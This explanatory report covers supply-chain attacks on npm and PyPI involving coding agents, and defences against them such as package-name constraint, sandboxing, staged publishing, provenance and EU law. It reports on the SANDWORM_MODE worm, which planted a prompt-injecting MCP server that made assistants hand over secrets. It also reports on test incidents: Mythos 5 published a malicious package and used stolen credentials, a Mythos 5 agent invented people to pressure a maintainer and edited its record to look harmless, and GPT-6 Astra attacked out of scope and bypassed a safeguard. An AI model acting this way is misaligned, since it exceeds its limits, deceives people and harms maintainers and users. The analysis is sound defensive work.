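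Overlap in what the checks miss matters even more when the checks are good. If review and scanning each catch 90% of payloads, 1% get past both when their misses are independent, and 10% do when they miss the same payloads. Overlap is likely when both checks examine the same lines and the harmful code is somewhere else, such as in a dependency or on a server. It can also happen when a reviewer mainly checks an AI tool's findings, because, as Manji points out, the reviewer may miss what the tool misses.

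Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which its engineers had missed. If scanning caught a third of the remaining payloads instead of half, the first row would give 1.3 harmful releases. This is only a rough guide to what a second check can add, because those bugs were honest mistakes that nobody had tried to hide.

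The number of people harmed depends on how many install the update. Suppose the calculator has 5,000 users with one machine each, and 80% of those machines install the update before the company withdraws it. The payload then reaches 4,000 machines.

If the payload is in a package instead, it can spread through the programs that depend on that package. Suppose 40 programs depend on it, and ten of them publish a new version that includes the bad release before anyone removes it. If each of the ten has the same number of users and update rate as the calculator, and none of their users overlap, the payload reaches 40,000 machines. Some of the ten may also be packages that other programs depend on, which would increase the total.

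A payload does not harm every machine it reaches, as the tiny thefts in the chalk and debug attack showed. But the calculator's advertisement would appear on every machine where someone kept using the program for a month.

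## Which real incidents have involved coding agents and malicious packages?

Coding agents have been both targets and attackers in real incidents. People have written worms that tamper with the agents on a programmer's machine and use them to steal secrets. During security tests in 2026, agents published a malicious package and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, although nobody had told them to do either. It is less clear how often criminals use models to write malicious packages.

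### Shai-Hulud and SANDWORM_MODE

A worm can spread through a package registry without a language model. A programmer installs an infected package, which searches the machine for passwords and tokens. If it finds a publishing credential, it releases infected versions of the programmer's own packages. Other programmers install those, and the process repeats. One such worm, Shai-Hulud, affected roughly 800 npm packages in September and November 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

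In February 2026, the security company Socket described a similar worm that also interfered with coding agents. Its name, SANDWORM_MODE, comes from a flag in its code. The attackers hid it in packages whose names resembled those of popular tools, including Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw, so someone trying to install a coding agent could install the worm by mistake.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* reported at least 19 malicious packages, published under two names. Five months later, CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) gave 19 as the total, so the early count seems to have been complete. The attackers published these 19 packages themselves, whereas the figure of 800 for Shai-Hulud counts packages that the worm affected, so the two numbers can't be used to compare how far the worms spread.

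SANDWORM_MODE stole credentials from programmers' machines and build servers. It could use stolen npm credentials to publish more packages, and stolen GitHub credentials to add malicious dependencies and automated jobs to other repositories. Raj (2026) recognised much of this from earlier attacks, including Shai-Hulud, in *SANDWORM_MODE*, an analysis for the security company Endor Labs. The malware's interference with coding assistants was more unusual.

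According to SC Media, the worm searched the disk for Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf, and added a malicious MCP server to the settings of any it found. The server used prompt injection to make the assistant send it secrets. The worm also collected users' API keys for nine AI providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A stolen key could be used to run the provider's models at the victim's expense.

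The worm used the assistant to help steal secrets, but did not need it to spread. A model that refused the add-on's instructions would have protected some secrets, but the worm could still have read other credentials itself and used them to publish packages. In the laboratory chains of infection, by contrast, most of the malicious instructions spread only if each agent followed them.

The altered settings could also outlast the package. npm has removed all the malicious packages, which prevents new installations but doesn't repair a machine that has already run one. A programmer who deletes the package also has to find the add-on in the assistant's settings and remove it.

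Several companies examined the worm's code, so there is good evidence of what it could do. How much damage it did is less clear. Socket thought the attackers were probably still developing and testing it, partly because a component designed to alter the worm's own code was dormant.

### Miasma

Another worm, Miasma, reached npm in June 2026. Accounts of it give conflicting dates and numbers, mostly because they describe different waves of attacks.

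| Start of wave (2026) | Packages hit | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Red Hat cloud services | 32 packages |
| 3 June, 23:30 UTC | Vapi's voice AI kit, then mostly one maintainer's packages | 57 packages, at least 286 versions |
| 14 July | AsyncAPI | 4 packages, 5 versions |

The June numbers come from *Miasma NPM Supply Chain Attack*, and the security company Snyk gives the same starting date for the first wave. The second wave began half an hour before midnight UTC on 3 June, and most of its packages came out an hour later, so an account could correctly date it to either 3 or 4 June.

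More than 50 of the 57 packages in the second wave belonged to a single maintainer, so the wave affected fewer people's accounts than packages. A worm that steals the credentials of a maintainer with many packages can infect dozens of them in minutes. Snyk says of the first wave that one developer who installs an infected version and can publish other packages is enough to start the next wave.

AsyncAPI is a standard for describing how programs exchange messages, and its packages include tools that generate code from those descriptions. Microsoft (2026) and the security companies that analysed the attack on these packages all date it to 14 July, but the companies count the packages differently. Semgrep's *Miasma v3 Hit 4 AsyncAPI Packages* (2026) lists three malicious packages, despite the "4" in its title. Korolevski (2026), in *Miasma Worm Returns to npm*, lists four, and Raj and Misal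 (2026) refer at one point to five.

These numbers are consistent if the attacker released five malicious versions of four packages, which is what Raj and Misal's figures add up to. Three of the packages came from the repository that Semgrep describes. The fourth came from a second repository and must have had two malicious versions if the other three had one each.

Raj and Misal put the four packages' downloads at about 2.96 million a week, and Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm packages* (2026) gives a similar figure of over 3 million. Raj and Misal's figure covers all versions, including the harmless ones, so it shows how many people the attack could have reached, not how many it did.

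The attacker used AsyncAPI's own release system. According to Semgrep, someone added a malicious commit to a branch of the project at 07:10 UTC under the placeholder name "Your Name". The commit might well have made a reviewer suspicious, but Raj and Misal found that the project published automatically from unprotected branches, so the code could go out before anyone read it.

The release system then built and published the malicious versions with provenance attestations, which are signed records of where and how a package was built. The attestations were valid because the project's own system had built the packages, although from source code that an attacker had changed.

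Datadog Security Labs thinks the attacker exploited a publicly known flaw in the build process to steal the credentials of the account that makes releases, but this has not been established. Raj and Misal list the attacker as unknown.

The malicious code ran when a program loaded the package, not when somebody installed it. Korolevski suggests this may have been a way to avoid npm 12's default block on install scripts. npm 12 came out the same month, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't confirm it.

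In July, Miasma seems to have behaved less like a worm than it had in June. OffSeq's *Miasma Worm Returns to npm* reports that the code contained modules for stealing credentials and for spreading, but that its main function this time was to install a backdoor through which the attacker could run commands on the victim's machine. Datadog says that the code stole credentials, which is compatible with OffSeq's account because theft need not have been its main function. The malicious AsyncAPI versions are not themselves evidence that the code copied itself, because they came from the attacker's commit to the repositories.

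Of the two worms, SANDWORM_MODE is the much clearer case of an attack aimed at coding assistants.

### Malicious packages written with AI

Attackers very likely use models to write malicious packages, since many models readily wrote malware in tests. This is hard to prove in a particular case because a published package contains the code but not any conversation that may have produced it. Tidy comments and a long, cheerful description are weak evidence because people write those too.

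The clues that AWS used to link the chalk and debug compromise to a North Korean group don't show whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code. In the North Korean PromptMink campaign, the record lists Claude Opus as co-author of the change that introduced the malware, not of the malware itself. A group that designs packages to appeal to coding agents may well use such agents itself, but this is an inference.

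Whether a person or an AI wrote the code also makes little difference to the victim. The attacker steals the same passwords, and the registry has to remove the package either way. AI authorship matters mainly if it lets attackers publish far more packages, or lets people publish malicious packages they could not have written themselves. Nobody can establish either by examining a single package.

In the clearest case of a malicious package written by a model, the model wrote and published the package during a test. No criminal was involved, and the model's developer has the full record.

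### The package that Mythos 5 published

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

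The model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also didn't limit where the model could search. Anthropic had left out the filters and monitoring it normally uses with its released models, but the models did have their ordinary safety training.

Only one of the incidents involved a package, the one mentioned earlier that 15 real systems downloaded. Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, found instructions for the fictional company's new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. The model wrote a malicious package and published it under that name on the real PyPI, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it.

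The package stayed on PyPI for about an hour, until the registry's automatic security systems removed it. Fifteen systems downloaded and ran it, including a security company's scanner that routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The package sent that company's credentials to Mythos 5, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it had access to was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When scanners began to install the package, the model treated them as part of the exercise.

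Anthropic at first considered the three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as intended. It withdrew much of that judgement in a reassessment on 9 September, saying it should not have relied on the model's stated beliefs to make such strong claims about its actual beliefs.

The reassessment includes experiments that restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Fresh copies of the model, shown single pieces of the same evidence without the history of the run, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

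The second account is more convincing because it is based on experiments and not just on the model's own explanations. It also reflects worse on Anthropic's product, so self-interest is unlikely to explain the change. Anthropic has published the transcript and agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access for its own investigation.

In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of bounds, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were still willing to take a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In a simulated replica of the PyPI incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was a simulation. Because they were right, it is hard to know what they would have done on the real internet.

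Anthropic's searches suggest that such incidents are rare. The company first reviewed 141,006 test runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident that this review had missed, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems in January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Dividing four incidents by 481 million would give a misleading rate, because a model can attack the outside world only if it has internet access, and many of those transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking.

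### The maintainer who refused malicious code

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, reported a different incident, in which an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent invented several people and used their accounts to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code.

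The maintainer refused. When someone questioned the pull request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, which protected their machine.

AISI discovered the incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and stopped the runs within about an hour. It then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, which involved seven models. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs.

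| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

This exercise was also a capture-the-flag challenge, but AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. OpenAI, whose model took two of the actions, says the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not cover how the agents could use the internet.

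In some runs, faulty instructions also made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going out of bounds. This is a poor excuse for the agent, which could have stopped and reported the problem. AISI found that agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty instructions don't fully explain the behavior.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, while Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the actions "impacted real people and organizations". Both can be right, because the maintainer had to deal with a dishonest contributor and several invented supporters even though the code was never merged. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being careful. The same attempt might have succeeded at one of the many projects that now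 merge some changes without anyone reading them.

AISI (2026) published a further investigation on 23 October, the same day as Anthropic's separate assessment. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes simulated repetitions of the exercise. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated.

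Anthropic replayed the incident from a point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Every replay started from a run that had already led to the attack, so the 83% is not the chance that a run of the exercise will go wrong. In the original test, 21% of Mythos 5's runs included at least one unsanctioned action, and most of those actions were part of a single agent's sustained effort.

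Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent problems in models from other companies, so Mythos 5 is less of an outlier than the comparison makes it look. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in one. This seems right, since Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation when it attacked real targets.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulated tests

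AISI's next test of this behaviour kept the agents away from real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack on simulated software outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI tested Astra before its public release, with its cyber filters switched off. AISI dates the finding to 28 September and compares only OpenAI's models.

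According to Help Net Security, AISI then changed the instructions to limit the exercise to named systems inside the local test network. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

Earlier AISI results, which OpenAI included in Astra's system card, show more precisely how much clear instructions can help. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra pursued supply chain attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet use, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they forbade it. The 12% and 29.2% figures come from different evaluations, so they don't show that Astra's behaviour got worse.

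One explicit rule reduced the rate of attacks thirtyfold, which is encouraging because anyone who uses an agent can write such a rule. The lower rate would still mean about 40 attacks in 10,000 runs. But these runs involved difficult hacking challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve, so there is no reason to expect the same rate when an agent is working on a simple program such as a calculator.

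Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. A programmer who leaves an agent to work overnight may create a similar situation, because nobody is there to answer the agent's questions.

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra and Sol ranked in the opposite order. OpenAI says Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The first two rows of the table come from OpenAI's tests, as Gooding reports them, and the last row comes from AISI's tests.

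| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorised target | 0% | 48% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 34 | 73 |
| Completed an out-of-scope supply chain attack | 29.2% | 6.3% |

One possible explanation is that Astra is the more capable hacker, since completing an attack takes ability as well as willingness. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. The tests also put the models in different situations. A model could respect limits better in most work and still be more dangerous when a task is very hard and there seems to be a way round.

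The coding tasks are the closest of the three to everyday programming, since OpenAI based them on its employees' use of Codex. Astra's 34 flags are about one per 1,600 tasks. In one case, Astra extracted a credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a deployment script to get past a safeguard. Both were harmful steps an agent took while working on somebody else's request, though neither was an advertisement or a worm.

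The main weakness of AISI's result is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and may behave differently when it believes the targets are real. AISI thinks the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. AISI had turned off OpenAI's standard safeguards, which are designed to block these attacks.

### Unprompted advertising and self-copying code

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an agent adding advertising or self-copying code to a shipped product without being asked. Mythos 5's package stole credentials, and the GitHub project never merged the code that Mythos 5 submitted. Copilot's tips were unrequested promotion, but they appeared in descriptions of changes rather than in the products.

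The closest thing to unprompted spreading happened in AISI's July test, when one agent left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. One agent thus passed the means of an attack to others without any person arranging it, although AISI describes the messages as offers of collaboration, not as requests to copy them.

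In August, AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. This is only mildly reassuring about hidden payloads, because an advertisement that appears a month after release is easy to miss. Even if someone found one, the project's history might not show whether it came from a person, an agent or a dependency. Anthropic and AISI could reconstruct what their agents did because they had kept the transcripts. A company without transcripts might be able to confirm that its calculator contained a payload, but not that an agent had put it there unprompted.

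## Which checks stop such code?

Some checks reliably stop particular payloads, but no check stops every payload. An unwanted advertisement can pass more checks than password-stealing code can, because most of the checks look for stolen data, known malware or a suspicious publisher.

### While the model writes

A warning in the prompt made agents refuse many hidden tasks, but a model can still fail to follow it. A stricter method removes the unwanted answer from the model's possible outputs. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to block invented package names.

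A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and at each step it scores every token it could write next. PackMonitor acts only while the model is writing a command that installs Python packages. It compares the possible tokens with a list of every package name on PyPI (706,618 at the time of the experiments). If no listed name begins with what the model has written of the name plus a given token, PackMonitor sets that token's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The model can finish a name only if the whole name is on the list.

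Searching the whole list at every step would be slow, so PackMonitor converts it in advance into an automaton, a map of which characters can follow which. The conversion takes about 4.4 seconds, but loading the finished map takes less than a tenth of a second.

The researchers tested five small open models. Without PackMonitor, 155 of the 1,847 packages DeepSeek-Coder recommended (8.4%) did not exist. Asking the model to check its own answer reduced the rate only to 7.6%, and adding real package names to the prompt reduced it to 5.8%. With PackMonitor, none of the five models recommended a nonexistent package. In a separate test, retraining DeepSeek-Coder on clean examples cut its rate from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on the HumanEval coding benchmark fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

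PackMonitor's rate of invented names is zero by design, because the list that limits which names it allows is also used to decide which names are invented. The measured slowdown is more informative. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, and the largest delay was 0.58 seconds, although the paper puts the worst case at about 0.2 seconds. HumanEval scores did not change, but its exercises require short functions, so PackMonitor would have had almost nothing to restrict.

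PackMonitor has the same weakness as a registry lookup. Once an attacker registers made-up-package, the name enters the next copy of the list and PackMonitor allows it. Liu and colleagues recommend refreshing the list regularly, but this can add new malicious packages as well as legitimate ones. The design also accepts a custom list, so a company could restrict the model to packages it has already approved. That would be a much better safeguard, though someone would have to approve each package.

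PackMonitor might also turn a harmless error into a wrong installation. In the paper's example, a model is about to write "google-protobuf", a package that does not exist. The real package is called protobuf. If the model has already written "google-", PackMonitor can only steer it towards a real name that begins that way. The user then gets the wrong package instead of an error message. The researchers did not measure how often the permitted names were the right ones.

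The tests of PackMonitor covered only installation commands in chat answers, not dependency files or the work of a full coding agent. PackMonitor also needs access to the model's scores, so only the vendor could add it to most commercial agents.

### While the agent works

An agent can work in isolation, usually in a container or virtual machine that holds little besides a copy of the project. If the agent runs a malicious package there, the package finds no wallet, saved passwords or other projects to infect. A container that discarded changes to the agent's startup file was also the only complete defence against AgentWorm.

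Isolation protects the programmer better than it protects the program's users. Someone eventually copies the finished code out of the container, and any advertisement in it, like the calculator's, is copied too. Isolation also fails if someone sets it up wrongly, which is how Mythos 5 was able to publish a package on the real PyPI.

A company can also limit which addresses the machine may contact, but the protection depends on which ones it permits, as two of the 2026 worms show. The malicious AsyncAPI code downloaded its second stage from IPFS, a public file-sharing network, according to @IT's *npmサプライチェーン攻撃は新段階に ClaudeやCursorを狙う自己増殖マルウェアの正体* (2026), which reports an analysis by GMO Flatt Security. A machine that could reach only npm and GitHub could not have fetched it. But that limit would not have blocked the data theft by a worm that started in August from keyv, a widely used caching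 package. That worm sent its stolen data to a public GitHub repository, according to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*.

Network limits would also help against dishonest resellers of model access. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes two settings files that sent Claude Code's traffic to unknown intermediaries instead of to Anthropic. The files were valid and contained no malicious code, so the new destination was the main clue.

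An agent that can reach only permitted addresses may be unable to read a library's documentation. It may then do worse work or stop, and its user will be tempted to permit more and more addresses.

### Keeping publishing credentials away from the agent

A coding agent usually has to build and test a package, which does not require permission to release it. npm now lets maintainers separate release from these steps through staged publishing, as @IT's *「悪意あるnpmパッケージをインストールさせない」 GitHubが発表した2つの防止策* (2026) explains. An automated job uploads a version to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication.

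Since September 2026, maintainers have also been able to create tokens that can add new versions to the queue but not publish them. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that these tokens can still make other changes, such as moving the labels that determine which version npm installs by default. Someone who stole a token could presumably use it to make npm install an old version with a known flaw.

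Staging should be especially useful against worms. The keyv worm spread using publishing tokens taken from build servers. With staging, every copy would have waited for somebody to approve it.

This protection depends on the maintainer checking each release before approving it, and someone who approves twenty releases a week may stop checking. An attacker can also trick the maintainer with a phishing email, as happened with chalk. The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) warns that similar emails could capture npm's newer login sessions. These sessions typically last two hours, and uploading malware takes only minutes.

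Short-lived credentials don't help much if the malware is already inside the build. Boris Cipot of the security company Black Duck told SC Media that attackers now run code in the build environment and take its temporary tokens. The attacker then looks to the registry like the project's own build system.

### Scanners and dependency review

Before a merge, a scanner can compare the code with known malware or search it for suspicious patterns. A scanner that looks for theft typically searches for code that reads a secret and sends it somewhere. An advertisement does not follow this pattern, because a banner downloads a picture, a redirect opens a web page as a help button would, and a clipboard payload writes text without having to read anything.

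Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe a code editor extension that no antivirus engine on VirusTotal had flagged more than a week after someone submitted it. The extension contained a payload from an old political protest. The payload created an empty file with a message in its name and displayed a heart, but stole nothing, which makes it close to an unwanted advertisement.

Scanners can also miss theft if an attacker writes the instructions for it in ordinary language. A file of instructions for AI agents included orders to send passwords and keys to an outside address and not to mention it. The file had gone undetected for nearly two months when the two researchers wrote about it.

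They recommend Code Insight, a VirusTotal tool that uses AI to describe what a file would do, and report that it detected the danger in these cases. However, both work for Google, which sells the service, and they chose the examples. They don't give a catch rate or a false-alarm rate. The tool also reported that a public coding assistant sent the contents of the user's clipboard to a server, behaviour they consider probably harmless. A reviewer would have to investigate many such reports to find the few that matter.

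GitHub's new AI Scan checks every pull request for vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026), but a well-written advertising banner has none for it to find.

Dependency review compares a project's packages before and after a change. For the calculator, it could show that a change meant to add an export button also added a cryptocurrency library, which a reviewer should question. The review should also cover indirect dependencies, where the PromptMink attackers hid their malware. OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* puts the average JavaScript project at about 683 indirect dependencies, so there is a lot to review.

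Most reviewers will therefore rely on a database of known bad packages, which may be out of date. On 9 September 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of dforge-mcp, an add-on for AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that when the security company CloudSEK described the attack eleven days later, neither GitHub's database nor OSV, another public database, listed this version.

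### Tests that watch what the program does

A behaviour test runs the finished program and records its effects on the machine. The test's author first writes down what the program needs to do. The calculator should save past results and write an export file when asked, but it does not need to open a browser or use the network.

The test then enters a weight and a height and presses every button. Before each press, it puts a known phrase on the clipboard, and afterwards checks that the phrase is still there. A stand-in for the browser records any address the program tries to open. To catch a virus, the test puts a few unrelated source files nearby and checks whether they change. Setting the clock forward by a month would reveal the delayed advertisement.

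A test that flags unexpected actions is probably the best automated check for advertising and self-copying code, because it doesn't depend on how ordinary the code looks. A person still has to decide whether each unexpected action is unwanted. For example, if the developer asked for a "copy result" button, the test has to allow that button to change the clipboard.

Payloads can escape these tests if they wait for a rare event or for an instruction from a server. Some malware also recognises test machines. The malicious AsyncAPI code stopped running if it detected a virtual environment, according to @IT. There seem to be no published figures on how many agent-written payloads these tests catch, so the argument for using them is based on how they work.

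### At installation

npm 12's default block on install scripts closes the usual route for malware. Socket says that almost every worm and credential thief on npm since late 2025 ran at installation. The block also stops some honest packages that have to compile code for each machine. An agent that wants a failed build to work might simply approve the scripts, which would defeat the purpose.

The new default protects only the machines that use it. The keyv worm used an install script on 4 August, almost four weeks after npm 12 came out, and still reached more than 1,280 packages. Many of the affected machines must have been using older versions of npm or other settings.

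Code could sometimes run during installation even with scripts disabled. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains that a dependency fetched directly from a Git repository could change which program npm used for Git, and so run code. npm added a setting to refuse such dependencies, and GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) says that version 12 would refuse them by default. Neither change stops code that runs after installation, such as the AsyncAPI malware or the dforge-mcp malware, which started when somebody launched the add-on.

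A minimum package age works against both kinds if somebody discovers the malware during the wait. The malicious dforge-mcp version was the newest for less than 36 minutes, and the chalk and debug versions were available for a few hours. A 24-hour wait would have kept out all of them. According to the technical blogger Stéphane Robert, the package manager pnpm has imposed such a wait by default since April 2026, while npm has offered one since February but leaves it off by default.

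Even if every user waited, malware could still be found during the wait, because security companies install new packages immediately to examine them. A scanner ran Mythos 5's package for this reason. A greater weakness of waiting is that an attacker can wait longer. A squatter can register an invented name and leave it alone for months, and the calculator's advertisement would go unnoticed through any reasonable waiting period. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to make exceptions.

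GitHub's package firewall sits between a company's machines and npm, and can block known malware and very new versions before they reach a laptop, a build server or an agent. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub crea un firewall per bloccare i pacchetti malware prima dell'installazione* reports that it is in public preview for GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers. An agent can't switch off the firewall's rules because they are enforced outside the machine it runs on, but it could bypass them unless the company also stops its machines from contacting npm directly.

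Pinning versions in a lockfile can keep out a bad new release, but if the lockfile already pins a bad version, the project will keep installing it. CloudSEK advises treating any lockfile that pins the malicious dforge-mcp version as a sign of possible infection. Since agents tend to regenerate lockfiles, a build should fail when the file changes without approval. Someone then has to update the pinned versions, or the project will miss security fixes.

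Publishers on PyPI could once add files to an old release, so a new file could belong to a version that looked years old. Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old, according to Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026).

### Signed provenance

On PyPI, one kind of provenance record identifies the account or automated job that uploaded a file, and another links the file to its source code and build instructions. PyPI's new security tab displays these records and warns users if a release comes from a different repository or workflow than the previous one, or if a project stops providing records. Such a change may be innocent, since projects sometimes move, and a package without any record may just be old.

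A valid build record shows where a package was built, but not that its source code was harmless. The malicious AsyncAPI, keyv and dforge-mcp releases all had valid records.

The Red Hat packages that Miasma infected in June passed even more checks. Unit 42 reports that the attacker used an employee's GitHub account to submit malicious code without any review. According to BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, the packages had valid provenance, npm accepted the releases, and the attacker never touched the protected main branch. Protecting the main branch does little if the registry also accepts releases built from other branches.

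Provenance is still useful after an attack. It identified the exact change behind the malicious dforge-mcp release, which would otherwise have been much harder to find. It also makes it harder for an attacker to publish unnoticed from an unknown machine.

### The Trusted Publishing flaw

Trusted Publishing is npm's alternative to long-lived publishing tokens. A maintainer tells npm which repository and automated job may release a package, as Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* explains. When the job runs, npm verifies its identity and issues a temporary credential.

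In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed that npm had identified GitHub repositories by name alone, without checking the permanent number GitHub gives each one. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that if a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a repository, someone else could register the old name, add a job with the expected filename, and receive permission to publish the package without stealing anything.

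Bloom demonstrated the full attack on its own package. It counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together have over a million downloads a month, or only several hundred each on average. Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom, said the count includes only packages whose old repository names were available to register. It is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw.

A package released this way would have valid provenance that named the attacker's repository. Help Net Security advises users to check that the provenance record names the repository the project should come from. This works if they know the project has moved, but if they only compare the name with the one in an older release, they may see no difference, because the attacker has taken the old name.

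Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced its fix on 2 October. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours if nobody uses it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub has not said whether it tied existing configurations to their repositories. This matters because the flaw exposed projects such as one that set up Trusted Publishing in 2025 and moved in 2026. Bloom says npm's connection to GitLab, a rival of GitHub, has the same weakness.

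Bloom also argues that agents make such flaws more dangerous because they install so much software. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, gives Bloom's estimates of about 70 agent-installed packages a month on a typical machine and almost 350 on a developer's. The first figure fits the reported average of three agents per machine, each installing 0.3 to 1.2 packages a day. The second is harder to reconcile with the rate given for developer machines, two to three installations a day, which makes only 60 to 90 a month. It fits only if about five agents each install at that rate. Even 60 to 90 packages a month are too many for a person to investigate properly.

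### After release

After the first Shai-Hulud attack, npm removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads with the same signs of infection, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. PyPI can quarantine a suspicious project while it investigates. These measures don't delete copies already installed. Five days after the malicious dforge-mcp version was withdrawn, the attacker's servers were still responding.

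To find those copies, a company needs an inventory of each product's components, often called a software bill of materials. It can then search for a bad version in minutes. The inventory lists packages, so it won't show a banner that an agent wrote directly into the calculator, or a malicious snippet copied from another program. The company would have to search the code itself to find those.

If the payload could steal credentials, the company has to replace them all. GMO Flatt Security advised AsyncAPI users to install a safe version and remove whatever the malware had left behind before changing their passwords and tokens, because the malware could otherwise steal the new ones. It could also change the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other tools so that it restarted when someone opened an affected project, so the clean-up has to cover those files too. Replacing every credential can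 interrupt a company's services for hours, but leaving a stolen one in use lets the attacker back in.

### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold or otherwise supplied commercially in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, its Article 14 has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect the products' security. They report to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

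A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the fuller notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

An incident counts as severe under the Act if it has put malicious code into a product or its users' systems, or could do so. A company that shipped the calculator with password-stealing code would therefore probably have to report it. It is less clear whether an unwanted banner counts as malicious code. The reporting duty does little to encourage companies to look for a payload, because they have nothing to report if they never find one.

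Most of the preventive duties start on 11 December 2027. They include taking care when choosing third-party components and keeping an inventory of at least the top-level dependencies. An inventory limited to top-level dependencies would have listed the PromptMink bait package but not the malware in that package's own dependencies.

Registries do not have comparable duties for the packages they host. According to the Act's preamble, hosting software on an open repository or package manager does not in itself make the host a supplier of it. Organisations that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use have lighter duties, including limited reporting.

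A vendor that sells a coding agent as installable software is the agent's manufacturer and has to report on the agent's security, but it does not become the manufacturer of everything its customers build. The company that sells the calculator under its own name is responsible for it, even if an agent wrote every line. The dietitian's web page probably falls outside the Act, because the Act generally excludes websites that don't support a product it covers.

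### Payloads and checks compared

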